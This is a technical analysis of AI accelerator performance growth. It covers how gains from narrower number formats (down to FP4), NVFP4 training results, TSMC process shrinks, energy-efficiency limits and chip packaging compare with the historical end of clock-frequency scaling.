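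More cores and other improvements recovered little of the lost growth for the general-purpose programs in the SPEC benchmarks. Between 1986 and 2003, clock growth supplied about 80% of performance growth, measured in logarithms. Without it, the 52% annual growth in performance would have been about 9%. Over the 19 years from 2003 to 2022, performance would have grown nearly 3,000 times at the old rate and about 5 times at the rate without clock growth. The recorded growth rates compound to about 15 times. That is three times the gain projected without clock growth, whereas the old trend would have given about 600 times that projection.

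Growth stayed at 23% for eight years, while designers used alternatives that frequency growth had made less urgent, and only later fell to the 9% given by subtracting frequency's contribution. This is a single case, and automatic use of several cores inflates the later numbers, but it suggests that forecasts that remove the lost source of growth and compound the rest can be too pessimistic in the first years and about right afterwards.

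Specialised chips recovered far more, for a narrower set of tasks. The 2001 roadmap estimated that hardware built for one function could be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors. AI accelerators are the clearest case. Dally's 1,000-fold gain from 2012 to the H100 is equivalent to doubling every year, faster than ordinary processors ever improved, although it compares peak rates and not measured performance. Faster clocks contributed little to the later part of that gain.

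Narrower number formats were part of that recovery. Without them, growth by Dally's accounting is about 1.5 times a year, almost the rate of general-purpose processors before 2003. Reducing bit width is therefore one of the sources of growth that replaced rising clock frequency in this field, and if formats stop at FP4, as assumed here, it will end too.

### How far the comparison with bit width holds

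Forecasters who extended the 52% growth rate were also extending the clock trend, just as those who extend headline accelerator gains are also extending the halving of bit widths. Number formats supplied a smaller share of the growth, between 20% and 49% in the accountings of NVIDIA's GPUs, compared with 80% for clock frequency in general-purpose processors.

Bit width and clock frequency have different kinds of limit. Bit width falls in a few discrete steps towards a known floor of one bit, and a buyer cannot make a two-bit number more precise by paying for more power. Frequency had no comparable fixed limit in view, but it ran into a power limit that depended on cooling, cost and how many transistors switched at once. That power limit has since risen. The 2007 roadmap assumed 200 watts per chip, while Hennessy and colleagues mention recent chips near 1,000 watts with liquid cooling.

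A limit should be easier to anticipate when forecasters can count how many steps remain before it, and the history of clock frequency offers a small test of this. Processors divide the work of each instruction into stages, and the slowest stage limits the clock frequency. According to the 2001 roadmap, frequency had historically doubled with each generation, with a factor of 1.4 coming from faster transistors and another 1.4 from putting less work in each stage. The roadmap's working groups measured a stage by the number of simple gate delays that fit into it. That number had fallen from 32 to 26 in one generation, and they put the practical minimum at 14 to 16. They therefore forecast that frequency would grow only with transistor speed from the 90-nanometre generation onwards.

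This was the right way to treat a one-time source of improvement, and the frequency forecasts failed mainly because of power. The lower limit on delays per cycle wasn't completely firm, though, since the 2007 edition assumed 12, fewer than the 2001 edition had considered practical. Four bits could turn out to be a similar limit, one that engineers get somewhat below without restoring the old trend.

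Parallel hardware is also a better replacement for narrower formats than it was for faster clocks. A faster clock sped up nearly every program without any change to the software, so the end of clock-frequency growth most affected work that had to run in sequence. Narrower formats speed up matrix multiplication, in which thousands of results can be computed in parallel. An AI developer can therefore use additional multipliers much more fully than a desktop user can use additional cores. Amdahl's law limits the gains less, although communication between chips restores some of that limit.

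Power is a harder obstacle because halving the bits reduced both the energy and the area needed for each multiplication, while a second multiplier of the same width uses as much energy as the first. Extra multipliers can therefore substitute for narrower formats only to the extent that energy per operation keeps falling or buyers accept chips that draw more power.

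## Gains still available from four-bit formats

Even if hardware formats stop at four bits, AI developers who train in BF16 or FP8 can still gain by switching to the FP4 circuits they already own. On a GB300, the FP4 peak rate is six times the BF16 rate and three times the FP8 rate. Chipmakers can also raise the FP4 rate by giving FP4 a larger part of the chip. Each of these gains can be made only once, but they delay the point at which the end of narrowing affects developers.

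### Why training is harder than inference

Developers moved inference to four bits before training. NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* described four-bit training as still in the research phase, when NVIDIA already offered NVFP4 for inference. Training takes three matrix multiplications per layer. The forward pass uses one to compute the layer's output. The backward pass uses the other two to compute gradients, which measure how the model's error depends on the layer's inputs and on its weights. Gradients are often tiny, and rounding errors that are mostly in one direction add up over many thousands of training steps.

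NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) combines four remedies:

- Stochastic rounding of gradients. A value of 2.2 lies between the FP4 values 2 and 3, so the chip rounds it to 3 a fifth of the time and to 2 otherwise. The average is then correct.
- Random Hadamard transforms, which spread an outlier over its neighbours. The values 8, 0, 0, 0 become 4, 4, 4, 4, for example, which suits a shared scale better. The chip transforms both inputs of a multiplication, and the two transforms cancel in the result.
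- One scale for each 16 × 16 square of weights. The forward pass reads the weights along rows and the backward pass along columns, and a square block gives both passes the same rounded values.
- Wider formats for about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers.

### Training runs in FP4

For the same paper, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, as NVIDIA lowered the learning rate. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding, the NVFP4 model scored 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%, a difference NVIDIA suspects is noise. The NVFP4 model kept 16% of its linear layers in BF16. With every linear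 layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling.

The choice of four-bit format also affects loss. In a comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, loss was about 2.5% higher than BF16 with MXFP4 and 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

In 2026 NVIDIA released two models trained with the method. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA calls the second run the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training that it knows of. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that run took about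 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. NVIDIA's 2025 paper said that training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP (10²⁵ to 10²⁶ or more), so the run was somewhat below frontier scale.

NVIDIA had no full BF16 run to compare the NVFP4 model with, so it copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. On average, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. The copies are only a proxy for a full BF16 run, because they may not recover everything lost to earlier rounding, although NVIDIA's previous tests suggest that they recover most of it. The NVFP4 run later diverged, but switching to BF16 didn't help, so FP4 probably wasn't the cause.

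Less reassuringly, *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that the gradients of 7% of the parameters were exactly zero by the end of training. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 over the same number of tokens, apparently because it rounds very small values to zero. The number returned to normal when NVIDIA switched that model back to BF16.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. They narrowed the final gap with BF16 to under 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and under 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. However, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in FP4. The ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, which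 is a reason to distrust short experiments in this field.

Most of this evidence comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, but its competitor AMD has similar results. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 20-billion-parameter model needed 20% more steps to reach a target loss when trained in MXFP4 than in BF16. A method that stops weights from flipping between neighbouring FP4 values reduced this to 5%. The researchers checked the loss only every 768 steps, and 5% is a single interval, so the true difference could be noticeably smaller or larger. They also simulated FP4 on chips without FP4 circuits, so the experiment does not show whether FP4 training is faster.

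### How much time FP4 saves

Measured savings in training time are much smaller than the peak rates suggest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4 made training of a 4-billion-parameter model about 20% faster than BF16, on hardware whose peak FP4 rate is four to six times its peak BF16 rate. By Amdahl's law, this is the speedup expected if FP4 accelerated only about a fifth of the original training time by the full factor. The model is small, and larger matrices would probably give a larger speedup.

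The AI developer Thinking Machines Lab started from FP8, which leaves less to gain. Its *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, from November 2026, describes a model that uses NVFP4 for the forward pass in its expert layers and FP8 for the backward pass. Pretraining was 8% faster and reinforcement learning 20% faster than with FP8 throughout. The forward pass is one of three equally large multiplications, so tripling its speed could make training at most 29% faster, even if nothing else took any time.

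Reinforcement learning gains more because the model writes tens of thousands of tokens in each attempt at a task, and narrower weights shorten the memory reads that limit generation speed. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) found that NVFP4 reduced generation time on a 30-billion-parameter model, with reward curves close to those in BF16.

The best figure for a large model comes from the MLPerf benchmark. According to NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*, 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs using NVFP4 completed the Llama 3.1 405B training test in 64.6 minutes, 1.9 times as fast as 512 Blackwell GPUs using FP8. The peak rates of the two setups differ by a factor of 3. Some of the measured speedup may also come from software improvements between the two benchmark rounds.

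The layers not converted to FP4 also limit the speedup. The table gives the speed of FP4 training relative to training entirely in FP8 on the same GPU. It assumes that matrix multiplication accounts for all the training time, that 15% of this work stays in wider formats, and that every format runs at its dense peak rate.

| GPU | FP4 peak ÷ FP8 peak | Speed with 15% in BF16 | Speed with 15% in FP8 |
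|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| GB300 | 3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

On Rubin, a developer who left 15% of the work in BF16 and ran the rest in FP4 would train more slowly than one who used FP8 for everything, because BF16 runs at less than a quarter of the FP8 rate. This comparison slightly understates FP4's relative speed, since real FP8 runs also keep a few layers in BF16. The developer using FP4 would have to move the sensitive layers from BF16 to FP8, which NVIDIA's 2025 paper mentions as an option.

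### The 2024 estimate of the best bit width

In late 2024 it was doubtful that four-bit training would pay off at all. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models in formats of 3 to 16 bits. Most had 30 to 220 million parameters and saw up to 26 billion tokens, and the largest test models had 1.7 billion. They found that narrowing a model's numbers acts much like removing some of its parameters. For a model with N parameters and P bits per value, the effective number of parameters is roughly

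N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ is a fitted constant, and the cube is there because weights, activations and attention each lose precision. They took the cost of training to be proportional to N × P × the number of tokens. Fewer bits therefore pay for more parameters, but each parameter counts for less.

With an illustrative γ of 4, a model going from 16 bits to 8 needs 1.5 times as many parameters to keep its effective size. Going from 8 to 4 it needs 2.6 times as many, and from 4 to 2 it needs 4.1 times as many. Each halving of the bits allows only twice as many parameters for the same compute, so only the first step is a net gain. Kumar and colleagues estimated from their own fits that the best width is 7 to 8 bits, whatever the amount of compute, and warned that the move to narrower training might have to stop before going below 4 bits.

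Tim Dettmers, who researches efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University, called the work "the most important paper in a long time", according to The Decoder's *Scaling laws for precision*. He took it as evidence that the field had reached the limits of narrower number formats.

Later work has largely superseded the estimate for four bits. Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to integer formats and noted that floating-point results began to deviate from it at four bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating–Point Quantization Training*, presented at ICML 2025, reports that such integer-based laws fit floating-point training poorly. The NVFP4 runs also use fine-grained scales and keep sensitive layers at higher precision, neither of which the 2024 law included. QuEST, whose four-bit optimum was mentioned earlier, had already lowered the best width by improving the training method.

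The assumption about relative speed has also changed. Using 2.6 times as many parameters outweighs the gain from FP4 if it is twice as fast as FP8, but not if it is three times as fast, as on the GB300. The best bit width therefore depends partly on how chipmakers divide chip area among number formats. The warning about going below four bits has held up better, since none of the large training runs described here used a narrower format.

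### Moving chip area to FP4

The GB300 has as many transistors as the GB200 and the same BF16 and FP8 rates, yet its FP4 rate is 1.5 times as high. NVIDIA achieved this by using more of the chip for FP4, without a new manufacturing process. Rubin continues this shift, with an FP4 rate 8.75 times its BF16 rate, up from 4 times on the GB200 and 6 times on the GB300. With the GB200's ratio, Rubin would do 16 petaFLOP/s in FP4 instead of 35. On a log scale, the change in ratio accounts for 62% of Rubin's FP4 gain over the GB200.

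Shifting area to FP4 can't continue for long. If FP4 circuits take up 40% of a chip's arithmetic area, giving them all of it would raise the FP4 rate 2.5-fold and leave nothing more to convert. The useful limit comes sooner, because models still need some wider arithmetic. If 15% of the work stays in BF16, that part already takes 61% of the time on Rubin at peak rates. Another shift of the same size would raise the ratio of FP4 to BF16 rates to 19, and the BF16 work would then take 77% of the time. Moving that work to FP8 would postpone the problem, but FP8 circuits also need area.

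### A forecast that relied on both gains

A forecast from September 2025 was that price-performance in pretraining could rise about fourfold above trend by 2027 or 2028. It combined the gains from switching to FP4 with those from a planned version of the Rubin rack that would add 144 CPX chips to the usual 72 GPUs. Each CPX chip has a single compute die and cheaper memory than the GPUs, so it adds a lot of arithmetic at low cost.

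NVIDIA had not yet given a dense FP4 rate for Rubin, so the forecast halved the stated 50 petaFLOP/s to 25 and the CPX chip's 30 to 15. A rack with 72 Rubin and 144 CPX chips would then do 72 × 25 + 144 × 15 = 3,960 petaFLOP/s, 11 times the 360 of a GB200 rack in FP8. Dividing 11 by an assumed 1.5-fold increase in cost gives 7.3, and dividing that by the twofold gain expected from a new manufacturing process gives 3.7.

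NVIDIA has since put Rubin's dense rate at 35 petaFLOP/s. The second column below uses that rate and reduces the CPX rate in the same proportion. The third column leaves out the CPX chips because the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack that NVIDIA launched in 2026 has only the 72 GPUs.

| | September 2025 | Updated, with CPX | Updated, GPUs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP4 per GPU (petaFLOP/s) | 25 | 35 | 35 |
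| Dense FP4 per CPX chip (petaFLOP/s) | 15 | 21 | – |
| Rack relative to GB200 in FP8 | 11 | 15.4 | 7 |
| Assumed relative cost | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Gain above trend | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 to 3.5 |

The forecast underestimated the GPU, but without CPX the gain is smaller than predicted. CPX chips might also have fallen short of their peak rate in training. A chip with a peak of 20 petaFLOP/s and 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth needs matrices of about 7,500 × 7,500 to reach that peak, while the expert matrices in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* are only 2,048 × 5,120.

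All three columns also include a full factor of 2 for the switch from FP8 to FP4. If 15% of the work stays in FP8, the factor is 1.7, and the gain for the rack without CPX falls to between 2.0 and 3.0. If the switch brings only the 8% that Thinking Machines Lab measured, the gain is 1.3 to 1.9.

### Formats narrower than FP4

The Open Compute Project's Microscaling specification, the industry standard behind MXFP4, defines floating-point formats of eight, six and four bits, and none smaller. In its 2026 training work, AMD uses this standard and is still trying to make four-bit formats match BF16.

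NVIDIA's position is less clear. It advertises Rubin's AI training and inference rates for NVFP4, and the GPU's three-bit mode is only for storing weights. Dally has said that future GPUs will use some methods below four bits, but he did not name a format or a rate. Forecasters therefore have reason to allow for some further gain, but no stated speedup to put into a projection. If NVIDIA introduces a narrower format, the history of FP4 suggests that training will benefit only after a delay. Blackwell was NVIDIA's first architecture with FP4 circuits, and developers are still working out how to train with them as its successor arrives.

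## Smaller transistors and energy per operation

Smaller transistors speed up a chip in every number format, so they will still help if formats stop at FP4. They come from the manufacturing process, the steps a factory uses to print transistors and wires. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes NVIDIA's GPUs and most other leading accelerators, and its published plans run to 2029. Its process names, such as N3 for 3 nanometres and A14 for 14 ångströms (1.4 nanometres), are labels, not measurements. Neighbouring transistor gates in a 3-nanometre process are about 48 nanometres apart (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*).

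### What a new process supplies

A new process fits more transistors into each square millimetre. It also lets a designer use less energy per switch or run a slightly faster clock, or get part of each gain, but not both in full. TSMC says that its N2P process makes a circuit 18% faster than N3E does at the same power, or cuts its power by 36% at the same speed.

For a chip that has reached its power limit, energy matters most:

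operations per second = power limit ÷ energy per operation

At the same power, cutting the energy per operation by 36% allows 1 / 0.64 = 1.56 times as many operations per second. Now that supply voltage no longer falls in step with transistor size, transistor density only determines whether the circuits for those operations fit on the die.

The extra circuits may not fit in the same area, because TSMC expects N2P to raise the density of a typical chip by only 15%. A designer who fills that area gets 1.15 times as many circuits, which at the old clock frequency draw 1.15 × 0.64 = 74% of the old power. The remaining power can go into a faster clock. TSMC's speed and power figures imply that power rises with roughly the 2.7th power of speed, so the clock can rise about 12% before the chip draws as much power as the old one. The total gain is then 1.15 × 1.12 = 1.29. Getting the full 1.56 at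 the old clock frequency would take 36% more silicon, which means larger or additional dies.

### TSMC's claims from N3 to A14

The table gives TSMC's figures for each process. Logic density counts only computing circuits, while chip density is an estimate for a mixed chip.

| Process | Compared with | Volume production | Power at equal speed | Speed at equal power | Logic density | Chip density |
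|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E | N5 | 2023 | over 30% lower | about 20% higher | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| N2P | N3E | 2026 | 36% lower | 18% higher | 1.2 times | 1.15 times |
| A16 | N2P | 2026 or 2027 | 15–20% lower | 8–10% higher | – | up to 1.10 times |
| A14 | N2 | 2028 | 25–30% lower | 10–15% higher | over 1.2 times | close to 1.2 times |

The original N3 entered volume production in 2022, and N2 followed in the last quarter of 2025. The A14 ranges come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). When TSMC (2025) first announced A14, it gave only the upper ends of those ranges, 15% more speed or 30% less power.

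Sources disagree on when A16 will enter volume production. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) scheduled it for the second half of 2026, but in April TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) relayed a report that it had slipped to 2027. An industry report in August still listed the start as the fourth quarter of 2026.

Two more processes, A13 and A12, are due in 2029. TSMC (2026) describes A13 as a direct shrink of A14 that takes up 6% less area. A12 will add to A14 the same new power wiring that A16 adds to N2P. TSMC has promised benefits but given no numbers.

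Multiplying these steps gives the gain over N3E. The last column repeats the calculation from the N2P example, with die area and the power limit fixed.

| Process | Operations per joule | Operations per second per mm², same clock | Operations per second, same area and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2P | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| A16 | 1.8–2.0 | up to 1.27 | 1.5 |
| A14 | 1.8–2.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| A12 (assumed) | 2.2–2.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

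The table relies on two estimates. The first uses the 2.7th-power rule to convert N2P's 5% speed advantage over N2 into about 12% less power, because TSMC compares A14 with N2 rather than N2P. The second, in the A12 row, assumes that the new power wiring will help A14 as much as it helps N2P.

Accelerators usually reach buyers a year or more after their process enters volume production. Rubin, a 3-nanometre chip, arrived in 2026, three years after N3E. According to supply-chain reports in 凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), NVIDIA's Feynman architecture will use A16 and appear in the second half of 2028. An accelerator on sale in 2030 would therefore most likely use A16 or A14. That gives about 1.9 times as many operations per joule as N3E, or 17% a year from 2026, if designers can add silicon. With fixed die area and power, the gain is about 1.5 times, or 11% a year.

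A chip that already uses N3P, a refinement of N3E, has less to gain. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* lists N3P as using 5–10% less power than N3E, which lowers the factor of 1.9 to between 1.7 and 1.8, or about 15% a year.

TSMC's longer record gives nearly the same rate. A company slide described in 3DTested's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* shows power efficiency rising 4.2-fold between N7 in 2018 and A14 in 2028, or 15% a year. Speed at equal power rises only 1.83-fold over the same decade. Part of the 4.2-fold gain is still a target because A14 isn't in production yet.

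### On-chip memory and wafer prices

Logic density overstates how much more a designer can fit on a die, because part of every chip is memory, and the cells of SRAM, the fast memory beside the computing circuits, have almost stopped shrinking. Each cell stores one bit, usually with six transistors. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* gives the cell's area as 0.0199 square micrometres in N3, only 5% smaller than in N5. In N3E, it is back at N5's 0.021 square micrometres.

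TSMC's chip density allows for this by assuming a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware. If only the logic shrinks, by a factor of 1.6, the new area is

0.5 / 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.81

of the old one, so density rises 1.23-fold. TSMC's figure of 1.3 is slightly higher, presumably because some of the other circuits shrink too. Even if logic took up no space at all, the density of such a chip could only double.

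The later processes look better on this measure. For N2P, a logic gain of 1.2 and a chip gain of 1.15 imply that memory and analogue circuits shrink by about 9%. For A14, the same calculation gives roughly 15%. Both results depend on TSMC still using the same mix, and neither is a measured cell size, but they suggest the stall at N3E wasn't permanent.

Accelerators also differ from TSMC's typical chip. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as the GB200's GPU on the same number of compute dies. That is closer to the gain in logic density from N5 to N3E than to the 1.3-times gain for a mixed chip, perhaps because so much of an accelerator is arithmetic circuitry. But transistor counts are a loose guide, because the GB200's GPU already had 30% more transistors per die than the H100 without moving to a new full process generation.

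Higher density lowers the cost of each circuit only if wafer prices rise by less. A wafer made in N2P has to cost less than 15% more than one made in N3E, or a mixed chip gets no cheaper per circuit. TSMC doesn't publish prices for each process, so the evidence on this is indirect:

- Manufacturing has become more complex. James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, attributes higher 3-nanometre costs to layers that need several exposures with extreme-ultraviolet light. N3E returned some layers to single exposures, but lost part of N3's density gain.
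- TSMC told investors in January 2026 that the equipment and buildings for a given monthly output of N2 wafers cost substantially more than for N3, and that A14 will cost even more.
- Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, relayed a report that TSMC plans to raise prices for advanced processes by 5–10% in 2027. Customers who want extra capacity for high-performance chips would pay another 10–15%.
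- TSMC's revenue grew 36% in 2025, while Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026) shows wafer shipments growing 21% over a slightly later twelve months. Revenue per wafer therefore rose by roughly a tenth, to around $8,000. This average covers old and new processes and includes packaging.

The reported increases for 2027 are the most informative, because they apply to processes that customers already use. A customer who paid both in full would pay about 25% more per wafer for the same density, which is more than N2P's 15% density gain could offset. The increases reflect more than TSMC's costs. Its gross margin rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so prices could fall relative to costs if demand weakened or a competitor caught up. For now, a forecast of performance per dollar should assume little or no gain from density, but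 the energy savings are more dependable.

### Backside power delivery and stacked transistors

In most chips, the wires that deliver power share the layers above the transistors with the wires that carry signals. As circuits shrink, there is less room for both, and voltage drops along the long, thin power wires. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other side of the transistors, leaving the front for signal wires. In TSMC's A16 process, vertical contacts connect the power wires directly to the transistors' sources and drains, according to 李 in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*.

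A smaller voltage drop saves energy because designers set the supply voltage high enough for the transistor with the worst connection, so the others run at a higher voltage than they need. If better wiring lets a designer lower the supply from 0.75 to 0.72 volts, switching energy falls by 8%, because it scales with the square of the voltage. TSMC's claim of 15–20% less power for A16 also includes other improvements over N2P, such as less crowded signal wiring.

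*Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that Intel already ships backside power in its 18A process, while TSMC's A16 was still a target and had earned no revenue as of November 2026. Moving the power wires to the back of the chip is a one-time improvement, which TSMC will make with A16 in the N2 family and with A12 in the A14 family.

A further step would be the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which stacks the n-type and p-type transistors that current processes place side by side. CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, builds each logic gate from pairs of these transistors. Stacking could at most halve the area of a pair, and would save less in practice because both transistors still need contacts and wires.

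TSMC's announced processes through 2029 all use nanosheet transistors, whose gates surround thin horizontal sheets of silicon. Its CFETs, which stack one transistor on top of another, are thus unlikely to reach accelerators before the 2030s. Stacking also increases density more than it reduces energy use, because it shortens some wires but the transistors still use energy to switch. An accelerator at its power limit would therefore gain less from CFETs than the saving in area suggests.

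### Efficiency growth and rising chip power

Accelerator efficiency has improved faster than TSMC's processes alone would explain. Epoch AI's analysis *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) finds that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs has doubled every two years. Among chips rated for 16-bit matrix operations, Meta's MTIA reached 2.1 trillion operations per joule and the H100 1.4 trillion. For GPUs measured only in FP32, Ho and colleagues cite a slower doubling time of 2.7 years, or growth of 29% a year. The FP32 trend is safer for forecasts that assume no further narrowing of number formats, because the trend for leading hardware probably includes gains from the arrival of tensor cores.

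If new manufacturing processes improve efficiency by about 15% a year, they account for a little over half of the 29% and a little over two-fifths of the 40%, on a logarithmic scale. Better circuits and chip designs, including matrix instructions, supplied the rest. Matrix instructions can save little more energy, so efficiency growth could fall towards the 15% that processes supply.

Peak rates have also risen because chips draw more power. In Dally's figures for 2012 to 2024, NVIDIA's peak rate grew about 5,000-fold and its efficiency 1,250-fold, so power must have grown 4-fold. That is 12% a year, and it accounts for 16% of the growth in peak rate on a logarithmic scale.

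Power has contributed much more in recent generations. The H100 has a limit of 700 watts. Assume that a Rubin GPU draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, which is 2.6 to 3.3 times as much. Its dense peak rates then divide as follows:

| Format | Rubin's rate relative to H100 | From higher power | From operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 4.0 | 2.6–3.3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| FP8 | 8.8 | 2.6–3.3 | 2.7–3.4 |

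In BF16, higher power accounted for between two-thirds and 85% of the growth. The small efficiency gain is about what one process step should provide, since TSMC's power saving of just over 30% from N5 to N3E would raise efficiency by a factor of nearly 1.5. The larger FP8 gain came mostly from shifting circuitry towards narrow formats. These efficiency figures are the peak rate divided by the power limit, so they understate BF16 efficiency if Rubin draws less than its full power in BF16.

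Buyers have accepted this because electricity is cheap compared with the hardware. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price in 2023. At the same electricity price, a 2,000-watt chip would cost about $8,800 to run over the same period. Power per chip could therefore keep rising for a while before electricity became too expensive, but a data centre with a fixed electricity supply would hold fewer of the chips, so its total computing capacity would grow only with operations per joule.

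### The physical limit for CMOS

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS processors could ever become. They used four-bit operations, so their result needs no adjustment if number formats stop at FP4. Their model adds two costs, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

N is the number of transistor switches per operation, which they also took as the minimum number of wires to charge. Q is the energy per switch, C the wire's capacitance per unit length, L the length of each wire and V the supply voltage. They left out leakage, which they found negligible in this setting.

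| Quantity | Range for an ideal chip | Roughly today |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | – |
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 10⁻¹⁶ joules or more per gate |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | 2 picofarads per cm |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 240 nanometres |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.7 volts |

The lower bound on Q starts from Landauer's principle that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Reliable switching takes ten to a hundred times more energy. The lower bound on N comes from a four-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time.

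The researchers drew values at random from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the limit has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

They put the H100 about 207-fold below the limit. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, so they divided the limit by 16 to convert it to FP16, following the square rule for multipliers. Rubin has FP4 circuits, so it can be compared with the limit directly. At 35 petaFLOP/s and the assumed 1,800 to 2,300 watts, it does 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, which is 240 to 310 times below the limit. In BF16, with the same division by 16, it is only 130 to 170 times below. The results differ because Rubin's FP4 rate is less than nine times its BF16 rate, whereas under the square rule it would be sixteen times. A forecaster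 who applied that rule to the H100 would have estimated more FP4 operations per joule for it than Rubin is likely to achieve.

At 15% improvement a year, closing a 270-fold gap to the limit would take about 40 years, or 28 years if the limit is one standard deviation lower. Even at 40% a year, it would take 12 to 17 years. The limit itself therefore shouldn't slow accelerators by 2030.

The estimate is also optimistic as a guide to what engineers will achieve. The model includes only wires inside the arithmetic unit, so it omits reads from external memory, which Ho and colleagues put at about 5 picojoules per bit. That is enough energy for more than 20,000 FP4 operations at the estimated limit. In the 2022 industry roadmap they cite, gate spacing shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and wire capacitance does not fall. With their upper-end voltage of 0.6 volts, also from that roadmap,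 the energy to charge each wire would fall by a factor of only 1.7. Ho and colleagues call the roadmap pessimistic about gate spacing, and TSMC expects a similar gain in total efficiency by 2030. But closing most of the 270-fold gap depends on much lower voltages, far smaller transistors and simpler circuits, none of which is on TSMC's schedule.

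## More silicon per package

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a mask, called a reticle, onto a wafer. Each exposure covers at most 26 × 33 millimetres, so an ordinary chip can't be larger than 858 square millimetres. The V100, A100 and H100 all came close to this limit. To add more circuits than smaller transistors alone allowed, NVIDIA had to put a second die in Blackwell's package.

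### How CoWoS joins dies

TSMC's main method for fitting more silicon into a package is CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. TSMC sets finished compute dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can have. The interposer sits on a substrate, which spreads the connections out to the coarser spacing of the board. In CoWoS-L, the version NVIDIA uses, small silicon bridges under the edges of neighbouring dies carry the densest wiring, and a cheaper moulded material fills the rest of the layer.

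The fine wiring lets two dies work as one GPU. When NVIDIA announced Blackwell in 2024, it said the link between the chip's two dies carries 10 terabytes per second. Blackwell's NVLink connections to other GPUs carry 1.8 terabytes per second, and SemiAnalysis notes that this figure counts both directions.

Makers measure interposers in reticles, meaning multiples of 858 square millimetres. An analyst's figures in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* put Blackwell's interposer at 3.3 reticles and Rubin's at 4. TSMC can already make larger ones and plans to go much further:

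| Production | Interposer (reticles) | Area (mm²) | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5.5 | 4,700 | up to 12 |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 8,200 | 12 |
| 2028 | 14 | 12,000 | 20 |
| 2029 | over 14 | over 12,000 | 24 |
| 2029, wafer-scale (SoW-X) | 40 | 34,300 | up to 64 |

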